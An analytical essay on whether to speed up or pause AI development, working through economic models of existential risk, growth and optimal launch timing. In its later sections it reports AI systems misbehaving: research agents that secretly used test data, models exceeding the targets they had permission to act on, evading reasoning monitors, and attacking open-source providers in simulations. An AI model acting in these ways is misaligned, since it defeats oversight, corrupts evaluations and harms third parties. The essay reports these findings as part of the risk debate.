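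Long-run survival is possible in this model only if utility curvature, γ, is above 1. The planner balances the utility of consuming 1% more against the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilization. With γ above 1, the value of civilization approaches an upper limit while the utility of another 1% shrinks towards zero, so the hazard the planner will tolerate also shrinks towards zero. With γ below 1, the value of civilization and the utility of another 1% grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ equal to 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over time finite.

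Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that, under the same condition, the benefits of faster growth come mostly in the short run, while the loss from extinction is permanent. Their argument for speed is therefore about safety, and it is strongest under the condition that most weakens Cowen's argument about compounding wealth.

The worked example uses a discount rate of 2%, growth of 2% and γ of 1.5. It begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year. Risk keeps rising for about 25 more years and then declines. In the very long run, consumption grows at only 0.8% a year, because people spend most of what technology adds on safety. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

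Suppose technology jumps forward by ten years. Humanity skips a decade in which the hazard rate would have climbed from 0.1% to 0.12% a year, and cumulative risk falls by 0.011. The probability of survival rises by about 1.1% in relative terms, or 0.7 percentage points.

That is a modest return on an acceleration that, by Ord's estimate, might take ten years' work from everyone alive.

A longer acceleration would reduce risk somewhat more, because people who expect a richer future also have more reason to protect it now. With the example's numbers, if exponential growth gave way permanently to growth in proportion to some power of time, humanity could survive only if that power were above five. But a brief pause followed by normal growth would leave survival possible.

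### When development itself is the danger

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. Drawing faster does not change how many black balls the urn holds. To model this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate also depend on the speed of development, in proportion to Ȧ^ζ. Without a policy response, the risk from crossing a given range of technology is then proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

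| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total risk over a given range |
|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | −50% |
| 0.5 | −29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | +41% |
| 2 | +100% |

Jones's models assume a ζ of 1, so the speed of development makes no difference to the odds of survival. Faster development does bring any catastrophe forward, so people lose years they would otherwise have lived. If ζ is above 1, running two experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other. This could easily be true of AI if developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer and a faster schedule leaves them less time to learn. Nobody has measured ζ for AI or anything else.

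If all the danger comes from development, stopping forever is the safest course because it avoids every future experiment. But slowing down only postpones the experiments, and when ζ is below 1, it raises their total risk.

Policy can change these limits. When development speeds up, the danger at that moment rises, so a given sacrifice prevents more harm and the planner sacrifices more. Once society is already giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

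ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β at 2, as in the worked example, the limit is 5 for γ = 1.5, 3 for γ = 2, and 2 for γ = 3. If that were right, moving faster would be safe in almost any plausible case.

I would not be right, though, to apply these limits to the present without qualification.

In the worked example, the planner sacrifices nothing for another 25 years, and the limit stays at 1 until then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this delay is unrealistic, since real societies already spend something on safety. The higher limits also assume that one sacrifice protects against many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but not of safety equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. AI safety probably includes both kinds of protection. A method for detecting deception might work on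 many systems, but developers still have to test each new system separately.

### The speed that minimizes risk

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) combines state risk and transition risk, and concludes that the rate of technology growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk, so there is no tradeoff. According to a passage from the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

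Let v be the speed of development as a multiple of today's, s the state risk per year, and k the transition risk per year at today's speed, and suppose ζ is 2. What is now a year's worth of progress takes 1/v years, so its cumulative risk is s/v + k × v. At very low speeds s/v becomes very large, so the safest speed is always positive. The total is lowest when v equals √(s/k), which is faster than today's speed if s is greater than k and slower if s is less. The table sets s at 0.1%.

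| Transition risk per year at today's speed | Safest speed (today = 1) | Risk per year's worth of progress at today's speed | The same at the safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 2 | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 1.1% | 0.63% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 2% |

The median answer in the survey of AI researchers was a 5% risk of extinction from AI. If that estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over five years of development, the transition risk is about 1% a year, and the safest speed is about a third of today's. The safest speed is almost the same if ζ is 1.5, but it rises to today's speed if ζ is 1.1, and it has no upper limit if ζ is 1 or below. The 2025 result is therefore compatible with a large slowdown of AI, but whether it supports one depends on ζ, whose value is unknown.

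### From technology in general to AI

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, slides for a January 2025 economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) set out three things someone would have to believe for their argument to favor faster AI development. The first is that AI will soon speed up technology across the board. The second is that the danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much more than proportionally with the speed of development. The third is that policymakers balance consumption against safety well. Anyone who accepts all three should want faster AI even if their only goal is to reduce cumulative risk.

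The change of variables works only if AI speeds up every influence on the hazard rate together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where x now represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, so that x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. Every increase in speed therefore raises the risk in this example. Humanity's probability of survival is 14% when k is 0.5, less than 1% when k is 0.8, and zero once k reaches 1.

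AI could resemble the counterexample. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations move at much the same pace however quickly laboratories work. AI also speeds up AI research before most other things, since much of that research is software engineering. If acceleration brings AI forward by five years but biosecurity and international law by only one, humanity will face the same AI with four years' less preparation.

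AI may also speed up safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Dario Amodei's argument that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, safety progress depends partly on AI progress, not only on time, so delaying AI would delay some of the protection.

The same paper shows how a delay can lower risk if developers use it for safety research. In its scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same course of development, the chance falls to 8%, even when safety research is less productive than the scenario's central assumption. The delay adds state risk, but the knowledge gained makes every later step safer. The 75% comes from a worked example by a group of forecasters, and the productivity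 of safety research is also a guess, so the scenario shows how a delay could lower risk but gives little evidence of how much.

*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, the last of three forum posts about Aschenbrenner's draft, questions the idea that slower growth gives safety researchers more time, which assumes that growth speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. The post argues that the opposite may be true, because money for safety comes from very rich donors, while money for capabilities comes indirectly from ordinary consumers. This is a reasonable point about general economic growth, but accelerating AI development adds to capabilities directly. The post also mentions a counterargument, which a reader of leopold's thread attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many people can work on building an AI at once, but more of the work of making it safe has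 to happen in sequence. If so, extra money and people shorten the first job more than the second.

Timing is another difficulty. The graphs in Aschenbrenner's draft cover centuries, and another participant in the thread conceded that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never arrive. Explosive growth could bring wealth sooner, but for that to help, governments would need to have the wealth and respond to it before the most dangerous systems are built. The growth would come from those same systems.

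### How much risk there is to escape

Even if AI would protect humanity from all other risks, developing it a year earlier could spare humanity at most one year of those risks. Their size therefore limits the benefit of moving faster.

The 0.1% annual risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, which amounts to nearly 10% a century, matches a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. For natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, they cite an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, from research on past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals.

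Ord has estimated the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 19%, including the risk from AI. In the forum thread, the reader who made the comparison with rain estimated that between 0.3% and 4% would remain if growth stopped now, after removing AI and unforeseen technologies and reducing the risk from engineered pandemics. Trammell replied that the 19% covers the whole century and comes mostly from technologies people will develop later. As an illustration, he supposed that the current hazard rate is about 1% a century. He guessed that most of this comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might reduce it only to 0.8%.

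The Metaculus forecast in the previous section leaves about two percentage points for causes other than AI by 2100.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Most that a two-year delay could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's figure, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 0.1% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Forum reader, upper end | 0.04% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, causes other than AI | 0.03% | 0.05 |
| Trammell's illustration | 0.01% | 0.02 |
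| Forum reader, lower end | 0.003% | 0.006 |
| Natural causes | Below 0.0001% | 0.0002 |

All of these estimates are far below most estimates of the risk from AI. Even using the highest one, a two-year pause would reduce total risk if it lowered AI risk from 5% to 4.7%. The table also overstates how much risk faster AI development could avert, because even a safe and powerful AI would not immediately dismantle the world's nuclear arsenals.

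However, the estimates could be too low for the period of a pause. Existing AI systems may make it easier to build a pathogen, and that danger would continue during a pause on stronger systems. The forum reader similarly argued that stopping growth would be more worrying just after someone had invented a dangerous technology than just before. A pause that prevented better defenses while leaving existing systems in wide use could do more harm than the table indicates.

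### Whether the time of perils is temporary

The argument for moving quickly through a dangerous period works only if humanity is safer afterwards. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people usually assert this without much defense. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for this view but finds that the argument fails. Aschenbrenner's draft made risk depend on how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. For example, a society could cut its consumption sharply and still know how to make a pathogen.

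The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's objection, and it does answer the objection in its original form. But the new model requires β to be greater than α, which means that people can always reduce risk by keeping their consumption constant and spending all the extra output from new technology on safety. If β is smaller than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. No evidence shows which is the case, and Thorstad's doubt still applies to the assumption that β is greater, because no amount of spending might make safe a technology that anyone could use to kill everyone.

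If he is right, the cases for speed and for caution are both weaker. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, the break-even rule would justify a delay of up to ten years, rather than millions of years, to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, even with a temporary acceleration.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* accepted that the danger might be temporary but asked where humanity is now on the risk curve. If risk is low today and will peak at a very high level, it might be better to stop growing than to continue toward the peak. This is a good objection for people who want humanity to last a long time but not necessarily indefinitely. At Trammell's risk of 0.8% a century, a permanently stagnant world would survive for 12,500 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that when γ is below 1, growth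 can shorten civilization's life expectancy.

For an impersonal longtermist, staying put forever still looks like a poor choice, because even a 20% chance of getting past the peak to a future of a billion years is worth 200 million expected years. But staying put for two years, at a risk of 0.8% a century, adds only 0.016 percentage points of risk. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* similarly concludes that standing still has its own dangers, and that accelerating, steering and stopping all carry risks that must be weighed against each other.

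### Whether governments would buy the safety

The most damaging criticism of the wealth argument came from the researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the forum thread. He wrote that treating safety policy as a single global decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that made such decisions sensibly would have no nuclear arsenals, and it would have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop Covid-19. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and they can keep doing so however rich they become. If they solved that problem, they could already have low risk and high consumption.

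A defender of the model could answer that impatience matters more than rivalry. A country might pay ten times as much to prevent extinction if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, and many times more than that if it gave full weight to its future citizens. But caring about the future can also make rivals more determined to control it.

Spending so far does not suggest that policy is close to optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, around a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates what the world sacrifices for safety, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo when regulation blocks risky products. In their model, a proportional rise in wealth affects safety policy much as a proportional fall in the discount rate does. Persuading governments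 to care more about the future could therefore bring much of the same benefit without any new technology.

They say that policy failure could weaken or reverse their result. They also say that the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies and has no bearing on whether to slow particular parts of AI development.

Advocates of acceleration have used the paper more broadly. In *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis cites it to support his view that growth makes societies better able to deal with threats, though he notes Jones's more cautious conclusions. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, reprinted the abstract with the comment "Self-recommending". 2PM, a business blog, goes furthest. It presents the paper as proof that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, and applies the lesson to online retailers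 who postpone product launches. It acknowledges that innovation can be dangerous but claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The paper does not find this, since it leaves the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner single out the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto could be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety. Their model does not support that position. In the model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads them to regulate dangerous technology strictly sooner, so rejecting the regulation removes much of the reason to think that faster growth is safe.

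## How long to wait while AI becomes safer

Most estimates of the other dangers humanity faces imply that delaying AI by a few years adds little risk. Whether to wait therefore depends mainly on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime. Someone who expects to develop transformative AI eventually can treat the decision as choosing the best date to do so.

### The date with the best odds

Damon Binder proposed a simple model of this choice in 2021. Humanity can launch a superintelligent system at any time. Until then, it faces a constant hazard rate, b, from all other risks. The launch kills everyone with probability p. Otherwise, the danger ends permanently and humanity achieves its full potential. The only aim is to reach that outcome, no matter how late, so the model suits an impersonal longtermist with a very long horizon.

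If humanity launches after t years, its chance of success is e^(−bt) × (1 − p). Suppose safety work makes p fall at a rate r. Waiting another year then removes r × p of launch risk. But humanity might not survive the year, which costs b × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

r × p = b × (1 − p), or p = b/(b + r).

For example, let the background risk b be 0.1% a year, and let the launch risk start at 10% and fall at 10% a year. Humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes 23 years. Waiting that long raises its chance of success from 90% to 96.7%. Most of the improvement comes early. The first year of waiting removes almost one percentage point of launch risk and adds about 0.1 points of background risk. After ten years, the chance of success is 95.4%.

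The next table varies the two rates and holds the initial launch risk at 10%. The rates are continuous, so at 100% a year the risk falls by 63% in the first year.

| Background hazard (b) | Rate at which launch risk falls (r) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | None | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 years | 9.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 38 years | 3.8% | 92.5% |
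| 0.1% | 10% | 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 46 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 1 year | 9.1% | 90.0% |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, a few years are enough. If it hardly improves, waiting only adds background risk, so humanity should launch at once. With b at 0.1%, launching at once is best when r is below 0.9% a year.

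A larger background hazard shortens the wait. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and they face a higher hazard than humanity does. A government that feared a nuclear war might set b at 1%, and would then launch at a risk of 9%.

The model's most questionable assumption is that only AI can end the background hazard. If b stays constant forever, humanity is certain to die out without AI, so even a very dangerous launch is eventually worth trying. If people could reduce b by other means, such as disarmament or better defenses against pandemics, they could reasonably wait longer.

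### Counting the years before launch

Binder's model leaves out how well people live before the launch and the growth they miss. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends Jones's paper of almost the same name, includes both. In the post's model, the economy grows at 2% a year without AI and at 30% while AI is running, but running it carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can pause before switching the AI on and can switch it off later. In the main case, each year of pause cuts the annual risk by about 10%.

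The post originally concluded that no pause was worthwhile unless utility curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the program had settled on local optima. A new version found that pausing was best in some cases where the original table showed no pause.

Under these assumptions, with γ at 2, the best pause is about 14 years at a discount rate of 2% and five or six years at 4%. After the 14-year pause, society runs the AI for six years, compared with about two and a half without a pause, but the total risk of extinction still falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. The pause makes the future only about 1% more valuable because, with this much curvature, AI adds little to welfare.

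People in Jones's model should wait so long, even though they discount the future at 2% a year, because their lives are already good. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth six sevenths of the best possible year, so they lose little by waiting for better lives and would lose a lot if the launch went wrong. Binder's rule instead treats life before the launch as worthless. Discounting works like extra background hazard, so a 2% discount rate would raise b to 2.1% in that rule, and humanity should launch immediately at a risk of 10%.

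### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can help even if it doesn't make a system safer, because people may find out whether the system is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would kill everyone, and a year of testing would expose half of all fatal systems. Testing first would cut the chance of launching a fatal system to 5%. This information is valuable because the launch is irreversible. If people could recall a system that turned out badly, they could find out whether it was dangerous by launching it.

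*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies this problem in an economy where many industries could adopt a new technology and society learns about its risks over time. The best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They think AI may fit this case, because more capable systems would make both misuse and existential risks more damaging. If so, the prospect of explosive growth is not by itself a reason to hurry.

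In their model, people learn just by waiting. Gans instead assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use. Under that assumption, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harms, and faster adoption is generally better. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. For example, employers can stop using a biased hiring program once someone notices the bias. The argument works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from it. Smaller failures could still warn of larger ones, which is a reason to use today's systems widely while taking longer over much stronger ones.

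*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company decides in each period how far to scale it up but cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may also gain more than society from a success or suffer less from a failure.

They prove that one simple policy has the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and whichever of these preferences it has. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the company itself, and makes that the maximum. The maximum changes as the regulator learns more, so they call it an adaptive speed limit. The proof relies on the company being at least as keen on the technology as society is. Such a company would go slower than the limit only to keep open the option of stopping later, and society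 benefits from that caution too.

A second theorem covers a regulator that can't bind itself in advance. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit is still best when people can repair the harms over time. Their argument favors a cap that regulators keep revising, rather than a pause whose length they set at the start. But it gives no figure for the cap, which depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks the technology is and how quickly evidence arrives.

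### Pacing a laboratory

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies a similar problem. Its scenario uses judgments from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Development starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of control. At that speed, the laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.

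Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). At the usual level of effort, a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Gan derived this figure from the forecasters' judgment that a strict safety regime, which he represents as a one-year pause, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. At this rate the hazard falls by 64% a year, far faster than in Binder's example. If the forecasters are too optimistic about safety research, most of the results that follow are too optimistic as well.

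The value of pausing for another month is

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard from keeping the present model running. As Gan acknowledges, this is essentially Binder's comparison. At the start of the 18 months, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. After about 16 months the value becomes negative, because the laboratory's existing model is by then very dangerous and little of the development risk remains. That result assumes that the danger ends once the final system is complete.

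Stronger AI might make safety research more productive, which would be a reason to pause later. Bostrom's 2026 model, discussed in the next section, also includes this possibility. Gan tests the idea with a one-year pause in which the laboratory moves its computing power from capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research on the final system, relative to the first | Share of early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe risk if it starts in the best month |
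|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | 50% | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times | 50% | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting until there are better systems to study makes a noticeable difference only if early knowledge also becomes obsolete, and even then the difference is just three percentage points. When early knowledge keeps its value, it protects every later model, and that benefit outweighs a threefold gain in productivity at the end.

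A government might want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so it has to halve almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory does only safety research, which makes 17 months in all, and the deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, the halvings alone would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

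If safety research is at least 69% as productive as the forecasters think, the laboratory can keep both by devoting the first year entirely to safety. Its stock of chips quadruples in that year, so it then needs only an eighth of them to follow its original development path and can use the rest for safety. Customers receive nothing until the 30 months are over, which reduces the value of services over five years by 13%. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as the forecasters think, the loss would fall to about 4%. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces how much growth people must give up to be safe.

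Slowing down does harm if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that left only 7.7% of computing power for capability research would add enough state risk to raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

In the same scenario, Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether a laboratory has to slow down at all. It could divert computing power from its customers to extra safety research and leave capability research alone. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, and the laboratory does most of the extra work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

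Whether the computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the chips once development is finished. If they can go straight to serving customers, finishing late loses a lot, so taking computing power from customers now loses less. The answer reverses if customers would end up with less than about 64% of the total, or if capability research takes up more than about 64% of computing power at the outset. Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research somewhat would free computing power for safety with a smaller loss.

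Both papers assume that half of ordinary safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for instance when a laboratory studies the models its customers are using. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power that safety research receives. A laboratory that devoted all its chips to safety, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Extra computing power is therefore a poor substitute for time in this scenario, but Gan assumed this relationship between computing power and learning and did not measure it.

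### What makes AI safer

If safety improves mainly as time passes, a pause is valuable and extra money adds little. If it improves with research effort, developers could make AI safer without a long delay. If it improves mainly when researchers have stronger systems to study and work with, a pause on those systems would slow safety progress too.

The best recent evidence on effort is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the score to choose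 what to try next.

The agents reduced all ten faults. In each case the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven faults the humans addressed, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

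The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Each winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. The agents cheated in 2.4% of runs, for example by secretly using test data, and Chen and colleagues excluded the runs they caught. Still, the experiment shows that existing systems could do a large amount of safety research in a few days, and these systems would remain available during a pause on stronger models.

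These ten faults were suitable for automation because researchers already had tests for them. Much safety research has no such test. It is hard to score a method for discovering what a model knows but does not reveal, or an argument that a system smarter than its developers is safe. People have to judge such work, and so far AI has helped much less with that.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Humans would agree with the expert verdict on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, or about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from random guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar gap between models and humans in AI research generally. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that people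 later published. Blind reviewers rated the models' proposals nearly as well presented as the human papers, but much less likely to succeed.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains serious errors neither people nor AI notice. This could happen even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then launch an unsafe system believing it was safe.

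Successive models offer some evidence on whether safety improves along with capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved better overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also more able to hide bad behavior. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to act on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

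*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI has been fixing individual faults as they are found without removing their cause. It notes that two categories of violation were almost exactly as common as before. It also cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on providers of open-source software, in up to 12% of simulated cases where it was unclear whether Astra was allowed to use the internet. The Hugging Face test fits this criticism, since a developer is most likely to fix the kind of failure that has just embarrassed it. Safety may still have improved, but the criticism is a good reason not to treat a fall from 48% to zero as a similar fall in the risk of catastrophe.

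A single value of r in Binder's rule can be badly misleading if the risk from measurable faults falls quickly and the risk from hidden ones falls slowly. Suppose the launch risk is 10%, with 5 percentage points from faults that tests can detect, which fall at 50% a year, and 5 from hidden faults, which fall at 2%. Someone who knew only about the detectable faults would follow the rule and launch after a little over six years, believing the risk to be 0.2% when it was about 4.6%. Someone who knew about both would wait about ten years and still face a risk of 4%, because the hidden risk falls too slowly to justify the background hazard of a longer wait. Finding a faster way to detect and remove the hidden faults would do more good than waiting the extra four years.

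## The case for speed based on people alive today

A 23-year delay matters very little to someone who cares only whether humanity eventually flourishes, but many people alive today would die before it ended. Nick Bostrom made the impersonal case for patience in *Astronomical Waste*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view and asks when people who already exist should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die each day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

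### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

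(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The cut-off is higher still if life after the launch is also better, and much lower if medicine adds only 20 years.

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A reader on the forum LessWrong took the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under its stated assumptions. It leaves out the option of waiting, how the benefits are distributed, and the possibility that people value extra years less as they get more of them. Bostrom adds that even his fuller models do not by themselves support any particular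 policy.

The 97% figure refers to the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks the tolerable risk of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, because such a system might leave some or all people alive.

### When to launch

Suppose people can delay launching AI while it becomes safer. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, so life expectancy after success is 1/m₁. Let p be the probability that launching today kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces p.

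If people wait another year, they get a year of ordinary life. The launch risk also falls by r × p, which adds r × p/m₁ years to their life expectancy. But a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch, and each of those people loses (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. The gains and the loss are equal when

1 + r × p/m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the risk below which people should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

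For people with 40 years left to live, m₀ is 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. A 10% risk is below that threshold, so people who face it should launch at once. With the same inputs, Binder's impersonal rule delays the launch by 23 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1%.

The two rules use almost the same formula. Binder's threshold is b/(b + r), where b is the annual chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Since m₁ is very small, Bostrom's threshold is close to m₀/(m₀ + r). The thresholds differ because a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 25 times the 0.1% that Binder's example uses for b.

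The table compares Bostrom's published waits with the waits that Binder's rule gives for a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Fall in launch risk per year | Launch below this risk: existing people | Launch below this risk: impersonal | Wait from a 20% risk: existing people | Wait from a 20% risk: impersonal | Wait from a 50% risk: existing people | Wait from a 50% risk: impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
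| 1% | 69% | 9% | None | 79 years | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% | 8 months | 29 years | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.9 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The two views disagree most when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, most people alive today would die before it fell much, so they might as well take the risk now, while humanity as a whole could wait a century or more. When safety improves very quickly, waiting a few years at most is best under both views.

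Bostrom's rule overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but implies more than 200 million deaths a year. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people alive now are fairly young. At that rate, the threshold in the example falls from 19% to about 6%, and people who face a 10% risk should wait about four years. This is still far less than 23 years, but it is long enough to cover most proposed pauses.

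### How the answer changes

One of several complications Bostrom adds to this model is a discount rate on later years of life. At a 3% rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting lowers the cut-off in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%, and the threshold in the example of the timing rule from 19% to 15%.

Better lives after the launch raise the threshold instead. If a year of life becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 25% at the same discount rate, but no improvement could raise it above 34%. When life after the launch is good enough, people care mainly about living to see it, and if the risk is above 34%, waiting improves their chances. Discounting can also favor speed when life after the launch is much better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

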